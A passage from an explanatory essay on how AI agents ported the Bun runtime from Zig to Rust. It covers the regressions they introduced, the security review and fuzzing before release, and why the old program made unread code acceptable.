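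The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a check that Rust removes from the released program, so the line worked during development but was missing from the version that users would run. A reviewer comparing the code in the two languages could easily miss this.

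Another regression resembles the retry limit. The agents had set a block size to 64 where the Zig code used 2,048 or more, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The tests passed with the wrong number, but a reader could have learned from the comment above it that it was a stand-in until a later phase of the work.

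Sumner merged the code on 14 May but didn't trust it enough for a full release. The team first ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on 100 billion generated inputs. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. Willison independently found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program, which supports that claim. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, tested the new version against memory leaks and connection failures it had met in its own service, and reports that Bun handled them all. The full release followed on 20 August, according to Sumner and colleagues' *Bun 1.4* (2026).

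Prisma's tests are especially useful evidence because the company chose them from its own problems, without input from Sumner or Claude. They also covered faults in the old version, which a comparison with the Zig code would not have revealed. The agents had copied at least one old bug into Rust, where the smaller block size made it crash the program.

Sumner could accept so much unread code because the old program already defined nearly everything the new one should do. Most changes have no earlier program that defines the correct result. The payments developer wants `retry.py` to behave differently, so she has to decide what counts as correct and write the test for a lost confirmation herself.
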